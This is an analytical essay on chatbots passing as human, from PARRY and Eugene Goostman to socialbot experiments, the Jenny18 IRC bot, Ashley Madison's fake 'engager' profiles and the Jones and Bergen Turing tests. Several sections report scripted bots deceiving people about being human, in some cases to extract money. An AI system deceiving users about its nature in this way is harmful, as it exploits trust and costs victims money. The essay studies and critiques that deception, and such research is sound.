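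Apart from PARRY's persona, the design of the experiment also protected it. Colby and colleagues had found that an interviewer who knows about the program starts asking questions meant to unmask it, so they didn't tell the eight interviewers, although some suspected. The people who read the transcripts knew that a machine was involved but couldn't ask it anything. Sylvia Weber, a member of the team, retyped any of the psychiatrists' messages to PARRY that contained spelling mistakes, which would have confused the program. *Validation* mentions only three human patients for comparison, one of whom took part six times. Colby and Hilf conceded that their 1971 model would fail if experts in both psychiatry and computing could conduct the interviews themselves.

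### A patient who answered at random

In *Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes* (1973), Colby and Hilf tested RANDOM-PARRY, a version of PARRY that had no model of paranoia and printed PARRY's replies at random, whatever the interviewer typed. Two psychiatrists interviewed it, and Colby and Hilf mailed the transcripts, paired with transcripts of interviews with patients, to 200 other psychiatrists. Of the 69 who replied, 34 correctly identified the machine and 35 did not.

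RANDOM-PARRY served as a weak-system baseline, a system that takes the same test but is known to lack the ability being tested. Because it did as well as PARRY, PARRY's result can't be evidence that PARRY's three variables captured anything about paranoia, or even that PARRY responded to what people typed.

The psychiatrists had noticed the incoherence. Colby and Hilf also asked for ratings of the transcripts on several scales, and RANDOM-PARRY scored about 6 for thought disorder, compared with 3 for the patients, and 2.8 for failing to understand language, compared with 0.5. The incoherence didn't help the psychiatrists identify the machine, because they also expected a very ill person to make little sense.

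Psychiatrists also rated the ordinary PARRY differently from the patients. They found it more suspicious, angrier, more bizarre, less deluded and worse at understanding language. They did not rate its understanding reliably better than RANDOM-PARRY's. Colby and Hilf concluded that asking which witness was the machine had been too coarse a question, and that ratings would show them what to fix.

In 1974 Weizenbaum mocked the work on PARRY by proposing a model of infantile autism that needed only a typewriter with no computer attached, because it responded "exactly as does an autistic patient - that is, not at all". His criticism is fair to the transcript test, where the results with RANDOM-PARRY had already supported much the same point, but less fair to the ratings. Those did identify PARRY's weaknesses, and a silent typewriter would have failed on nearly every scale.

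### Eugene Goostman, aged thirteen

Three programmers in Saint Petersburg developed Eugene Goostman in 2001. The bot plays a 13-year-old boy from Odesa who has a pet guinea pig and writes English as a foreign language. Vladimir Veselov, one of the three, described a boy of that age as "not too old to know everything and not too young to know nothing". Judges can attribute his grammar mistakes to his being Ukrainian and the gaps in his knowledge to his age.

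In June 2012 Goostman won a contest at Bletchley Park in England, where the organisers reported that it had convinced 29 percent of the 30 judges. Since 29 percent of 30 isn't a whole number, the figure probably counts something else, such as conversations. Two years later, at the Royal Society in London, 33 percent of 30 judges took it for human. Each judge talked to five bots in turn, each time alongside a human, making 300 conversations in all. Kevin Warwick of the University of Reading, who organised the event, used a pass mark of 30 percent and announced that a machine had passed the Turing test for the first time.

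Goostman fooled ten of 30 judges, a small sample for such a claim. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 19 to 51 percent, so the result doesn't show that Goostman would fool more than 30 percent of similar judges. If two of the ten had decided differently, it would have scored 27 percent. The program could have narrowly failed in 2012 and passed in 2014 without any change to it.

Critics also objected to the pass mark, since Turing had offered his figure as a forecast, not as a threshold for intelligence. Other programs had already exceeded it. In 2011 Cleverbot, whose replies Corti and Gillespie later had a woman speak, won 59 percent of 1,334 votes at a festival. Warwick anticipated one objection by saying that a true Turing test doesn't set the topics beforehand and that his had left the conversations unrestricted. The rules did allow any topic, but the persona lowers what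 a judge can reasonably demand of the answers on all of them.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked Goostman some very simple questions. When he asked whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger, it replied that it couldn't make a choice right now. It said a camel had somewhere between two and four legs, perhaps three, and gave almost the same answer for an ant. Poor English or limited schooling wouldn't stop a 13-year-old from knowing that Everest is bigger than a shoebox. But the boy might be joking, and the smiley faces in the replies encourage that reading.

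Joking is an unusually good excuse because it can explain nearly any answer. In informal experiments in 1971, Colby and colleagues noticed that when a human witness joked or played games, ordinary judges couldn't distinguish him from a program with limited understanding. But the excuse can stop working. The psychologist Gary Marcus wrote that once a judge knows how such programs work, the constant deflection becomes obvious and even irritating. It is also hard to see a bot as witty when it repeats the same joke about a camel and an ant.

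Researchers still use personas when they test language models, which are more advanced than the simple bots. PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* describes a Turing test in which researchers told the models to imitate an introverted young person fluent in slang.

### A contest that ruled out the hard questions

Aaronson's question about the shoebox would have broken the rules of the first contest for Hugh Loebner's prize, held at the Computer Museum in Boston on 8 November 1991. The organising committee knew that no program of the time could pass as human in an open conversation, so it let each witness choose a single topic and required the judges to converse naturally, without "trickery or guile".

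The computer scientist Stuart Shieber, one of the referees, recalls in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994) how they tried to work out what the second rule meant. Someone suggested that judges could ask anything they might say to a stranger in the next seat on an aeroplane. On the topic of Washington, DC, a judge could ask whether the city had any zoos, but asking whether it was "bigger than a breadbasket" was a trick. Asking about marmosets in Washington seemed odd, but asking about marmosets in the Washington zoo was acceptable. Trick questions help a judge because almost anyone can answer them, and a program that matches keywords usually can't unless its author anticipated them.

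The committee recruited ten judges through a newspaper advertisement and chose them for having no special knowledge of computers. The judges talked to six programs and two people. Four people were supposed to take part, but the rented equipment failed, and the delay cut each conversation from about 15 minutes to seven. Each judge ranked all eight from least to most human, then drew a line to separate the machines from the people.

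Both humans had a better average rank than any program. But five of the ten judges classified the best program, Joseph Weintraub's, as human, and he won $1,500. Two judges made the same mistake about a program by Colby that discussed relationship problems, and one made it about a simulated seven-year-old. In total, eight of the 60 verdicts on programs were wrong.

The topic of Weintraub's program was "whimsical conversation", which Shieber points out is a style, not a topic, and in practice meant a series of non sequiturs. Nonsense therefore fit the stated topic, while a judge could take a reply that happened to be apt as a sign of a person. Shieber calls this "PARRY's finesse". After the contest, he asked Weintraub how he would have unmasked his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, or asking the same question several times, but the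 rules prohibited both.

A restricted topic can also make a human seem like a machine, because it invites witnesses to show expertise. Cynthia Clay, one of the two humans, talked about Shakespeare, and three judges decided that she was a computer. At least one of them thought that no human would know so much about him. The judges had no knowledge of computers and mistook her expertise for the contents of a database. She is presumably the participant whom Hayes and Ford mention as having written too well to be human.

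Mistaking Clay for a machine may also have led judges to call a program human. The committee had told them that at least two witnesses were human, and after the equipment failed there were exactly two. A judge who called Clay a machine had to call some program human to reach the minimum. The contest's director, Robert Epstein, replied that two judges had ignored the instruction, and that it could have forced the error in only two cases. He also noted that three of the five judges who were wrong about Weintraub's program had ranked it above at least one of the humans, which the instruction could not have made them do.

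More broadly, Shieber argues that limiting the subject of a conversation doesn't make it a suitable task for a simple machine. A calculating machine that only had to multiply even numbers, he says, would have been no easier to build. He compares an annual prize of this kind to a Renaissance competition for human-powered flight, which a man with springs on his shoes would win every year while the people studying birds won nothing. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who headed the prize committee, hoped the contest would at least reveal something about social psychology, but Shieber doubted it because nobody had designed the contest as a controlled experiment.

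Shieber's explanation of Weintraub's success has the same weakness. Each program had a different author and topic, so we can't tell from the result how many of the five judges the whimsy persuaded. A proper comparison would give one program two labels and assign judges to them at random. Weintraub won again in 1992 with the topic "men vs. women", although only three programs entered. Shieber attributes this win to the same strategy, which, if he is right, worked without the word "whimsical" in the topic.

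### Julia among the players

Contest organisers tell the judges that they are judging. Michael Mauldin of Carnegie Mellon University also ran his contest program, Julia, among people who had come to play a game. In the text game TinyMUD, many players at once type their way through imaginary rooms, build new ones and talk to whoever is there. Julia began logging in to TinyMUD games like any other player in January 1990. *What's An Agent, Anyway?* (Foner, 1993) describes how it kept maps, gave directions, carried messages, repeated gossip and sold quotations for a penny of the game's money. Players asked for these services by speaking to it as they would to anyone else.

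The setting makes bad conversation easy to excuse because several people talk at once and lines move up the screen before anyone can read them. When Julia couldn't interpret a sentence, it might reply that the words had "scrolled off my screen". A player would find that more natural than a request to rephrase.

In July 1992 a player whom Mauldin calls Barry spent 13 days courting Julia. Mauldin's log of about half their exchanges appears in the part of Foner's study called *A sociological look at muds, Julia, and those who interact with her*. Barry noticed almost at once that Julia answered much too fast, and he asked about it again and again. Twice it said it couldn't help because its map didn't seem to work, probably because a question beginning "how do you" resembled a request for directions. Another time it said it had PMS, and he promised not to bother it during "this chemical imbalance".

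On 21 July Julia asked Barry whether it had convinced him yet that it was a computer, and he answered that he guessed it was real. Later he told it that he gave up and that it was a fake, but the next day he was asking other players whether Julia was "for real or what". One of them explained that it was all macros, stored commands that a player can trigger with a few keystrokes. Barry said he needed to do some programming. Mauldin thinks Barry still hadn't realised that Julia was a program, and the answer about macros was compatible with a person being at the keyboard. Three years earlier, the stranger who argued with MGonz had also decided that a person was using macros.

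Foner wrote that it wasn't clear whether Julia had passed a Turing test or Barry had failed one. Barry also wanted something from Julia, so we can't tell from the log how much of his persistence was due to the game.

Another player, Lara, had no such motive. She had met Julia a few days before Foner interviewed her, and he took care not to tell her that it was a bot. She thought Julia was a dull person who would only talk about hockey, and wondered how such a fan could fail to know what the Stanley Cup was. She told Foner that perhaps Julia was kidding. She later wrote that she had been trying to "label" Julia with a condition such as Down's syndrome, and had felt compassion for it. After the interview she talked to Julia again, and within five or ten minutes its repeated questions made her realize it was a bot. Foner's interest may have prompted her to look more closely. Julia's hockey persona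 had also kept Lara from learning that it could give directions, because she had been avoiding it as a bore.

The setting made Julia's conversation hard to judge, but it also gave players other evidence, because the bot's habits were unusually visible. When a server restarted after a crash, bots were usually the first to reconnect, so experienced players checked the list of who was online for someone who had been connected longest and was never idle. They called this place the "'bot spot". Foner once found a human friend there, because the man's computer reconnected him automatically. Players also warned newcomers. About half of the players one newcomer met in two or three hours went out of their way to warn her about Julia.

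Mauldin also had to change Julia for contest judges. When a judge at one Loebner competition asked its age, Julia replied that it was one year and ten months old, which was correct but gave it away as a program. Mauldin added a contest mode that suppressed some of Julia's quick, factual answers to requests for information and made it claim to be 21 years and six months old.

### Accounts with friends in common

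On social networks, a bot can make contact without conversing. For *The Socialbot Network* (2011), Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues operated 102 fake Facebook accounts for eight weeks. Each had an attractive profile picture and posted random quotations taken from a website. The accounts first befriended one another so that none would look friendless. They then sent 5,053 friend requests to users chosen at random, who accepted 976, or 19 percent. Users accepted 22 percent of requests from accounts with women's names and pictures and 16 percent of requests from accounts with men's.

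The bots then sent requests to 3,517 friends of the people who had accepted, and 1,921 of these friends, or 55 percent, accepted. The rate rose to as much as 80 percent among users who had many friends in common with the bot. Over the whole experiment, Boshmaf and colleagues counted 3,055 acceptances from 8,570 requests.

Boshmaf and colleagues attribute the jump mainly to mutual friends. Psychologists call this social proof, the tendency to take what others have done as a sign of what is safe or correct. A user who sees that three friends know an account has some reason to think it belongs to a real person, although those friends may have reasoned the same way. But the users who shared friends with the bots weren't chosen at random. In the first phase, people with more friends were more likely to accept a stranger's request, and such people are also more likely to have friends in common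 with anybody. Some of the rise from 19 to 80 percent may therefore have come from these users' greater willingness to accept strangers.

Accepting a request is also different from believing that the account is human. Users may want a larger audience, like the picture, or accept everyone without thinking. Boshmaf and colleagues recorded clicks and didn't ask users what they believed. They also didn't send the same requests from real strangers, which would have shown how much of the 19 percent was ordinary openness to strangers. The experiment is good evidence that bots can get access to private data, which was its purpose. After users accepted, the share of their email addresses that was visible rose from 2 percent to 72 percent.

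An experiment on Twitter was better designed for comparing kinds of bots. In *Reverse Engineering Socialbot Infiltration Strategies in Twitter*, Freitas, Benevenuto and colleagues (2014) ran 120 bots for a month. Each bot had a male or female profile, was more or less active, and posted either only copied tweets or a mixture of copied and machine-made ones. The researchers tried each of the eight combinations with five bots on each of three groups of users: random people, software developers, and software developers who were connected to one another.

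This is a factorial design, and it lets one estimate the effect of each choice separately:

followers = q₀ + q₁ × activity + q₂ × gender + q₃ × posting method + terms for combinations

Each choice takes the value +1 or −1. If active bots averaged 90 followers and less active ones 50, for example, q₀ would be 70 and q₁ would be 20. Freitas and colleagues then calculated what share of the variation in followers each term accounted for. Activity accounted for the largest share in all three groups, with 54 percent among random users, 73 percent among developers and 49 percent among connected developers. Gender accounted for 21 percent among connected developers and less than 8 percent in the other two groups.

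These shares would add up to 100 percent even if every difference were luck. The researchers averaged the bots within each combination, which left eight numbers for each group, then fitted seven effects plus an overall average, and a model with that many terms fits any eight numbers perfectly. Chance alone would give each effect about 14 percent on average, and the 21 percent for gender is not far above that. The result for activity is more convincing because it recurs in every group. But the active bots also followed more people, and many users may simply have followed them back.

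The machine-made tweets came from a program that chose words by how often they had followed one another in the target users' own posts. One of them read "I don't have an error in it :)". Bots that used this method got more replies, mentions and retweets than those that only copied. Freitas and colleagues suggest that ordinary tweets are so informal and ungrammatical that people couldn't tell the difference. If so, people excused the bots' errors because they were on Twitter, much as PARRY's judges excused its errors because it was posing as a patient. The data don't establish this explanation, though, because a person can also reply to a tweet because it is strange. The comparison also left out the 38 bots that Twitter had suspended, and Twitter was more likely to suspend bots that posted machine-made text.

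The connected developers were the hardest group to win over. Freitas and colleagues note that this differs from earlier findings on Facebook, which might suggest the opposite, but they don't settle the reason. Perhaps shared contacts are less reassuring in a group whose members know each other well enough to ask who the newcomer is.

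## Do people believe a bot because they want to?

Barry was courting the bot Julia, so he had a reason to hope that a person was typing its replies. Psychologists call a belief motivated when someone holds it partly because they want it to be true. Motivated belief would be a separate cause of error from surprise or a clever persona, which can fool a judge who doesn't care about the answer. If desire matters too, two people who know the same things and read the same messages should reach different conclusions if only one of them hopes the writer is human.

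### An expert and his correspondent

Robert Epstein, the psychologist who had directed the first Loebner contest, was editing a 600-page book on the Turing test by 2007. That year he admitted in a magazine column, *From Russia, with Love* (Epstein, 2007), that he had spent nearly four months writing affectionate emails to a correspondent he had come to believe was a chatbot. He calls the correspondent Ivana and goes through the clues he had let pass.

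Epstein found the bot on a dating site, where its photograph showed a slim brunette who supposedly lived near him in California. Its English was choppy, so he assumed he was writing to a recent immigrant, which he didn't mind because all four of his grandparents came from Russia. Then the bot's emails said that the woman still lived in Russia. The distance would normally have put him off, but he kept writing because her pictures were attractive and the emails were warm. Her screen name was a variation on Amélie Poulain, the heroine of a French film who has a crush on a man and can't communicate with him in any conventional way, but Epstein didn't know enough about European films to worry about that.

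After two months they had never spoken by phone, and she was vague about meeting. He became "not suspicious exactly but at least concerned", though he knew that online dating is often slow. She kept writing about her mother and friends and never mentioned politics, books or music. She ignored his comment about Vladimir Putin's latest crackdown. He doesn't say how, or whether, he explained this to himself at the time.

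In January she wrote that she had been praising Epstein to a friend while they walked in a park. He wondered whether people in Nizhny Novgorod go for walks in midwinter, so he looked up the weather and found that it had been 12 degrees Fahrenheit (−11 °C) and snowing heavily. He asked her about it but got no answer. After that he read her emails carefully and saw that she barely responded to his and never answered a specific question. Finally he sent her a line of random keystrokes, signed "With love", and got back another long letter about her mother.

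Joseph Weintraub had recommended the same test for unmasking his own contest program. Epstein could have tried it on Ivana in the first week.

He gives two reasons why he didn't see through her sooner. He "wanted to believe that a beautiful young woman really cared about me", and the programmer had kept his expectations low by giving Ivana poor English. Eugene Goostman's developers excused its mistakes in the same way.

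Epstein may have been wrong, however, that a program was writing to him. The gibberish test showed that nobody had read his email with any care. A person pasting prepared letters into replies to dozens of men would have failed it too, and Epstein never traced the program or its author. If a person was sending the letters, Epstein hadn't mistaken a machine for a human, but he had still taken form letters as signs of affection for him, so the case bears on wishful thinking either way.

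His own explanation is harder to check because he came up with it afterwards, when he was embarrassed and looking for a reason. The attractive photographs do seem to have kept him writing after he learned where she lived. But he also looked up the weather in Nizhny Novgorod and devised a decisive test, which someone determined to keep believing would not have done.

### What wishful thinking should look like

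If people believe a bot is a person because they want to, they should notice signs that it is a bot and explain them away, whereas inattentive people would miss those signs. Believers should also put off any test that could settle the matter, even an easy one. Given the same messages, people should be more likely to believe the more they want the other party to be real.

Making excuses for a bot is not, alone, strong evidence that someone wants to believe in it, because people will excuse a lot in anyone they assume to be human. Most of the people who had doubts in the WhatsApp experiment also dismissed them, though they had much less at stake than Epstein. Lara found Julia boring and still came up with one charitable explanation after another.

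Better evidence about avoiding tests comes from a different kind of fraud. *The psychology of scams* (2009) presents research that psychologists at the University of Exeter did for the Office of Fair Trading, the British consumer regulator. They studied mass-marketed scams, such as fake lotteries, prize draws and miracle cures. They interviewed victims, compared victims' and non-victims' questionnaire answers, and mailed a simulated prize draw to members of the public.

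Some victims had avoided telling family or friends that they were replying to an offer. The psychologists thought it was almost as if these people knew "with some part of their minds" that they were being unwise, and feared that somebody else would confirm it. Asking a friend is one of the easiest ways to check a suspicious letter, so avoiding it looks like motivated belief. But someone who had decided to gamble might also keep quiet to avoid an argument.

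The Exeter psychologists also found that scams appeal to basic desires, including greed and the wish to be liked, and argued that this makes people less inclined to think a message through. Victims described themselves as less able than non-victims to resist the emotions that scams arouse, but they may have described themselves that way because they had already lost money to one.

The Exeter report also cites research suggesting that people tend to take in information that supports the decision they have begun to make, but become less selective when made to think about what they might lose. If so, motives can influence which clues people notice. This is part of Epstein's explanation, although the research concerned replies to scams, not beliefs about who sent them.

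The Facebook experiment came closer to varying desire at random. Users were somewhat more likely to accept friend requests from accounts posing as women, which could be due to desire or to seeing an unknown woman as less of a threat.

### Jenny18

If strong desire makes people credulous, a bot that offers sexual conversation should be hard to see through. In 2001 and 2002, Jake Kaufman, whose background was in music, not programming, ran such a bot on Internet Relay Chat (IRC), a network of public chat rooms and private messages. The bot, Jenny18, posed as a young woman who wanted to exchange sexual messages. Humphrys calls it the most amazing chatbot of all time.

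The users had no warning that they were talking to a program. They confided in it, begged for a photograph or an email address, and tried to move the conversation to the telephone. The script had its female character reply that there was only one phone line and she had to stay where she was. When a message made no sense to the bot, it asked for an explanation or typed something that would fit almost anything. One man asked it the same personal question at the beginning and end of a long conversation, and apparently never noticed that he was mostly keeping the conversation going himself.

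Kaufman told Humphrys that the key to fooling random people is realistic replies, rather than advanced learning algorithms and memory databases in themselves. He said people mostly chat in short utterances, so he didn't see how anyone could take a bot seriously if it spoke in full paragraphs. He gave Jenny18 about 500 different ways of saying "Huh?" or "I don't understand". A bot that understands nothing has to say this often, and with so many versions it rarely has to repeat itself.

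Humphrys agrees that writing the script matters more than artificial intelligence. Some of his classmates had built versions of ELIZA with a memory and much better sentence analysis, but they kept the therapist's bland replies or wrote slightly awkward ones of their own. The Loebner judges who marked down Cynthia Clay for her long, well-informed answers would have given Kaufman some support. Still, nobody put a cleverer program with a duller script into the same chat rooms, and Humphrys doesn't report trying his classmates' programs on strangers who hadn't been warned. Jenny18 shows that a program can fool people without sophisticated algorithms, but it doesn't show how much of its success came from its realistic replies and how much from the subject of the conversation.

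Humphrys thinks the sexual subject matter helped a lot in fooling users, because arousal distracts them even more than the anger MGonz provoked. He says the bot passed a kind of Turing test when some users responded physically. But people respond the same way to stories and pictures without thinking there is a person behind them, and Humphrys admits that some of these users may have been pretending.

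The requests for a telephone call are better evidence that users thought Jenny18 was a person, since there would be no point in calling a program. But they are hard to explain by motivated belief, because a call would have exposed the bot at once. Desire can give people who want a real partner a strong reason to check whether she exists, though it can also give people who want a fantasy a reason not to ask.

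### What Ashley Madison's records contain

Epstein had one correspondent and the record of Jenny18 is a handful of conversations, but the dating site Ashley Madison contacted millions of men. The site opened in 2002 for people who wanted affairs. In August 2015, hackers calling themselves the Impact Team published its customer database and a large amount of company email. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, later sued the owners.

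The site called its fake profiles "engagers". The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) counts 28,417 of them on the site in 2014, all but three female. Staff had assembled them from the photographs and details of members who had been inactive for at least a year. The company used these profiles to send winks, automated replies and stock messages to members without credits, and a man had to buy credits to write back. The complaint alleges that until April 2013 this often led people to pay. The FTC settled the case, so no court tested the allegations.

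The journalist Annalee Newitz had already estimated, in Gizmodo's *The Fembots of Ashley Madison*, that at most about 12,000 of the 5.5 million female profiles belonged to active users. Newitz had relied on three columns of dates that seemed to show when members last read or answered their messages. Two people who had studied the site's source code then pointed out that the columns recorded when a bot had last contacted each member. Newitz withdrew the estimate in Gizmodo's *Ashley Madison Code Shows More Women, and More Bots*. The leaked tables contained no record of human activity, so nobody could use them to count the active women.

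The same columns showed that bots had sent mail to 20 million of the site's 31 million men and started chats with about 11 million. Another column marked 70,572 accounts as bots, 43 of them male. That total is far higher than the FTC's count for 2014, and neither source explains the difference. *The Rise of Speculative Devices* (Light, 2016) gives the 20 million and 11 million as numbers of messages and chats. But the columns held only the date of the latest contact with each member, so the figures count men, and the bots probably sent many more messages.

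The chat bots were even simpler than ELIZA. They began with a greeting from a list that included "u busy?", "anybody home? lol" and several copies of "hi". If the man answered, the bot had a couple of longer flirtatious lines to send. Newitz found nothing after those and supposed that the bot then urged the man to buy credits. A comment in the code shows that a programmer randomised the bots' starting times so that they wouldn't all appear at once.

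People did some of the writing too. Managers paid staff and contractors to create profiles by hand, and one supervisor wanted something personal in most of them. She also forbade reusing a photograph in another state because members travel and might spot the duplicate. According to the leaked emails, the company also paid people to chat with men. Newitz noticed that the site exempted certain internet addresses in India and the Philippines from its spam sweeps, which suggests that people there may have been running fake accounts. So some men who thought a person had written to them may have been right, although that person was not the woman in the photograph.

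### How much did the bots sell?

Newitz later found company documents about the effect on sales. BGR quotes the finding that 80 percent of first purchases resulted from a man "trying to contact a bot, or reading a message from one". The blog Fabius Maximus (2015) quotes a matching figure, that only 19 percent of the men who paid did so after talking to a real woman. Kushner (2016), in *Scammers and Spammers*, more cautiously says that a fake profile had contacted about 80 percent of the visitors who became paying customers.

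The wording matters because bots contacted most men anyway. If they had sent mail to 20 million of 31 million men, or 65 percent, we should expect about 65 percent of paying customers to have heard from a bot even if the messages had no effect. Suppose that both percentages describe the same men. A man who had heard from a bot was then about twice as likely to pay as one who hadn't:

(0.80 / 0.65) ÷ (0.20 / 0.35) ≈ 2.2

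That may still exaggerate the bots' effect, since a keen man who logged in every day would probably have received more of their messages and been more willing to pay even without them.

Canada provides something closer to a comparison group. Gizmodo's *One Chart That Shows How Much Money Ashley Madison Made Using Bots* reproduces a chart from an April 2012 company email. The company turned the engagers off in Canada early in 2011 and turned them back on 14 months later. Revenue fell steeply after they were turned off and rose steeply after they were turned back on, apparently from about $60,000 a month to $110,500. The share of guests who became paying customers also fell and then rose.

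A general decline in business would not explain why sales recovered when the bots came back. But the email can cover only the first couple of months of the recovery, and the company may have changed its advertising or prices at the same time. The chart is fairly good evidence that bots sold credits, though it doesn't show what the men who bought them were thinking.

One of those men, Christopher Russell, was a Maryland bar owner going through a divorce. After getting daily notices that women on the site were interested in him, he paid $100 for 1,000 credits. The women who had approached him then didn't answer his messages. "I just figured they're not interested anymore," he told Kushner, and after a few months he stopped logging in.

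Russell explained away a clue, but his explanation was sensible. According to an email by a company analyst, which Fabius Maximus also quotes, a paying man wrote to 16 to 18 women on average. About 35 percent of them were engagers, and engagers never answered paying members. (Newitz did find code that apparently made an exception for men who had bought a "guaranteed affair".) Real women probably ignored many messages too. *Ashley Madison Used Chatbots to Lure Cheaters, Then Threatened to Expose Them* (Morris, 2016) reports that the site's new management put the ratio at five men to every woman. Russell could therefore infer very little from silence about whether a woman was real. The FTC's complaint says that customers had no way to tell, and if that is true, a man with no romantic hopes would have made the same mistake.

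### Belief, a cheap gamble or a game

Buying credits to answer a message is also different from believing that a woman sent it. Suppose that a man would value an affair at V dollars, that credits cost C dollars, and that he thinks the probability of the message leading to an affair is p. If he simply weighs the odds, he will pay when

p × V > C

Ashley Madison's cheapest package cost $60. A man who values an affair at $1,000 should pay if he thinks the chance of it leading to one is above 6 percent, so he can pay even while thinking that the message is almost certainly fake. Some of the victims interviewed at Exeter had reasoned like this. They recognised that something was wrong with an offer but thought the prize was large enough, compared with what they had to spend, to be worth a try.

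Stronger desire increases sales whether men are gambling or deceiving themselves. It raises V in both cases, but it raises p only if they are deceiving themselves. We can't tell the two apart from sales figures, even with millions of customers. That would require asking the men for their p, ideally with a reward for accuracy, and the company had no reason to do that. Gambling doesn't describe Epstein well, because he thought he was in a romance and felt humiliated when it ended.

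Inattention explains part of Epstein's case, since he seems to have read the emails carefully only after the walk in the snow. It could also explain why a man with several chat windows open fails to notice a repeated line. In the Exeter study, though, victims said they put more effort into analysing scam offers than non-victims did. The psychologists point out that many non-victims throw such letters away at a glance, so they have little effort to report. People may also put the effort into finding reasons to reply. Victims often knew more than average about the subject too, for instance from playing legitimate lotteries, just as Epstein knew about chatbots and was still fooled.

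Some users may have been playing. Ashley Madison's terms of service, which were more than 10,000 words long, included a statement that some profiles existed for users' entertainment and were "NOT conspicuously identified as such". Light points out that a man might knowingly and happily chat with a bot, in which case he hasn't mistaken a machine for a person. Kushner raises a similar possibility, that men wouldn't have been so easy to dupe if they hadn't been enjoying themselves.

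The company also had an interest in this view. In a statement covered by Fortune (2015), it said that 70 percent of its revenue came from repeat purchases and that this proved its customers were happy. But a man still waiting for his first reply may also buy more credits. Some customers were happy. Men wrote to Newitz about women they had met through the site, and a few had fallen in love. Others were clearly not playing. Russell joined a lawsuit to get his $100 back, and Morris mentions a customer who demanded a refund because he had discovered the women messaging him were bots. We can't tell how common such men were, because men who were content to play along had no reason to complain.

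### The men who did not reply

Fraudsters can also succeed by finding the few people who are already credulous, without making anyone more so. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, used this idea to explain why so many fraudulent emails tell an absurd story about a fortune in Nigeria. People who reply but never pay take up a fraudster's time. Herley's *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* shows that when potential victims are rare, only a small fraction of them are worth pursuing. Popular Science's *Those Nigerian Scam Emails Spin an Outrageous Yarn for a Reason* explains that an implausible story therefore helps the fraudster by driving away all but the most gullible.

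Suppose, using invented figures, that each correspondence costs the fraudster $20 in time and each victim pays him $2,000. If a plausible letter draws 1,000 replies, five of them from people who will eventually pay, he takes in $10,000 but spends $20,000. If an absurd letter draws only 50 replies, four of them from people who will pay, he takes in $8,000 and spends $1,000.

Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley has no data on which emails succeed. The familiar Nigerian story may come mostly from beginners who copy it because it is easy to copy, and who rarely earn anything.

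A bot doesn't need an absurd story, because each extra conversation takes almost no effort. Ashley Madison made little effort to choose its targets. Light opened an account for his research and registered as a single straight man, but he hid the profile and wrote in it that he was gay. The site still sent him 75 messages in just over three months encouraging him to connect with women.

The users who paid were still a self-selected minority. The FTC counts 15.8 million male profiles from the United States and a little over 1.4 million American customers who ever paid. Even if all of those customers were men with one profile each, about 91 percent of the male profiles never led to a payment. Their owners may have recognised the bots, lost interest or objected to the price. The conversations with Jenny18 are also a selected sample, because Humphrys picks out the ones that went furthest and doesn't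 say how many users left after a line or two.

The Exeter psychologists estimated that 10 to 20 percent of people are particularly vulnerable to scams, and found that those who had responded to one scam before were more likely to show interest in another. A bot that writes to 20 million men will reach many such people. If they make up most of those who reply, we can learn from the replies how many vulnerable people there are, but little about whether desire would change an ordinary person's judgment.

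To test whether desire affects belief, an experimenter could have people chat with either a scripted bot or a human stranger. A randomly chosen half would be offered a prize that they would win only if their partner was human. Everyone would also earn a small reward for accurately estimating the odds that their partner was human. If desire affects belief, the people hoping for the prize should give higher odds after reading the same replies. Another group should win the prize only if their partner was a machine, since desire can also make a verdict less favourable, as when raters mark down work because they believe an AI made it.

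The human strangers are necessary because people who hope to talk to a human might give everyone higher odds of being human, including the real people. Ashley Madison's records don't allow a comparison between bots and humans, because they show which men heard from a bot but not how the same men responded when a real woman wrote "hi".

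## How do simple bots do when judges are looking for them?

Unlike most of Ashley Madison's customers, judges in a Turing test know to look for bots. They also meet real people under the same conditions, so we can compare their verdicts on bots and people. The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen have run a series of these tests since 2023, each including ELIZA, using its DOCTOR script, alongside modern language models. Judges usually caught ELIZA, but it passed for human in 17 to 23 percent of its games. It sometimes scored as well as models that can write essays and computer programs.

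Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, included the old program ELIZA because a high score alone doesn't show whether a machine imitates people expertly or the judges are credulous. ELIZA serves as a weak-system baseline, as RANDOM-PARRY did for the psychiatrists. If judges can't tell ELIZA from a person, their failure to spot a better machine is little evidence that it imitates people well.

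### Two tests with a single witness

In the first test, reported in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) used social media to invite people to a public website. In each game, a visitor chatted with one witness for up to five minutes and then said whether it was a human or an AI. In the 4,730 games that Jones and Bergen analysed, the witness was a person, ELIZA, or one of two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, given one of many prompts.

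Judges called ELIZA human in 22 percent of its 171 games. Every version of GPT-3.5 did worse, with the best reaching 20 percent. GPT-4 scored from 6 to 50 percent depending on its prompt, and several versions also did worse than ELIZA. Real people scored 66 percent.

The lowest of these figures are unreliable. The website gave more games to the prompts that were doing well, so the 6 percent comes from only 18 games. Visitors got no reward for judging well, and some human witnesses pretended to be machines for fun.

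The 2024 test was smaller but better controlled. Jones and Bergen recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants, and assigned them at random. Each person played only once. ELIZA again scored 22 percent, while GPT-3.5 scored 50 percent, GPT-4 54 percent and real people 67 percent. This time both GPT models had the same prompt, a revised version of the best one from the public test, with instructions to act young, a bit sassy, very brief and careless about spelling.

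In both tests, judges mistook about a third of the real people for machines, so they leaned towards answering "AI". A score of 50 percent in such a test therefore doesn't mean that judges couldn't tell a machine from a person. In the 2024 test, they called real people human significantly more often than they did GPT-4.

### ELIZA against a real person

Jones and Bergen (2026) let judges compare the machine directly with a person in a later experiment, reported in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They recruited 126 psychology students and 158 paid workers from Prolific, and analysed 1,023 games. In each game, the judge exchanged messages with two witnesses, one human and one machine, at once on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which was the human, how confident they were and why. Each participant played up to eight rounds, half as a judge and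 half as the human witness. A typical conversation had eight messages, so the judge saw about four from each witness.

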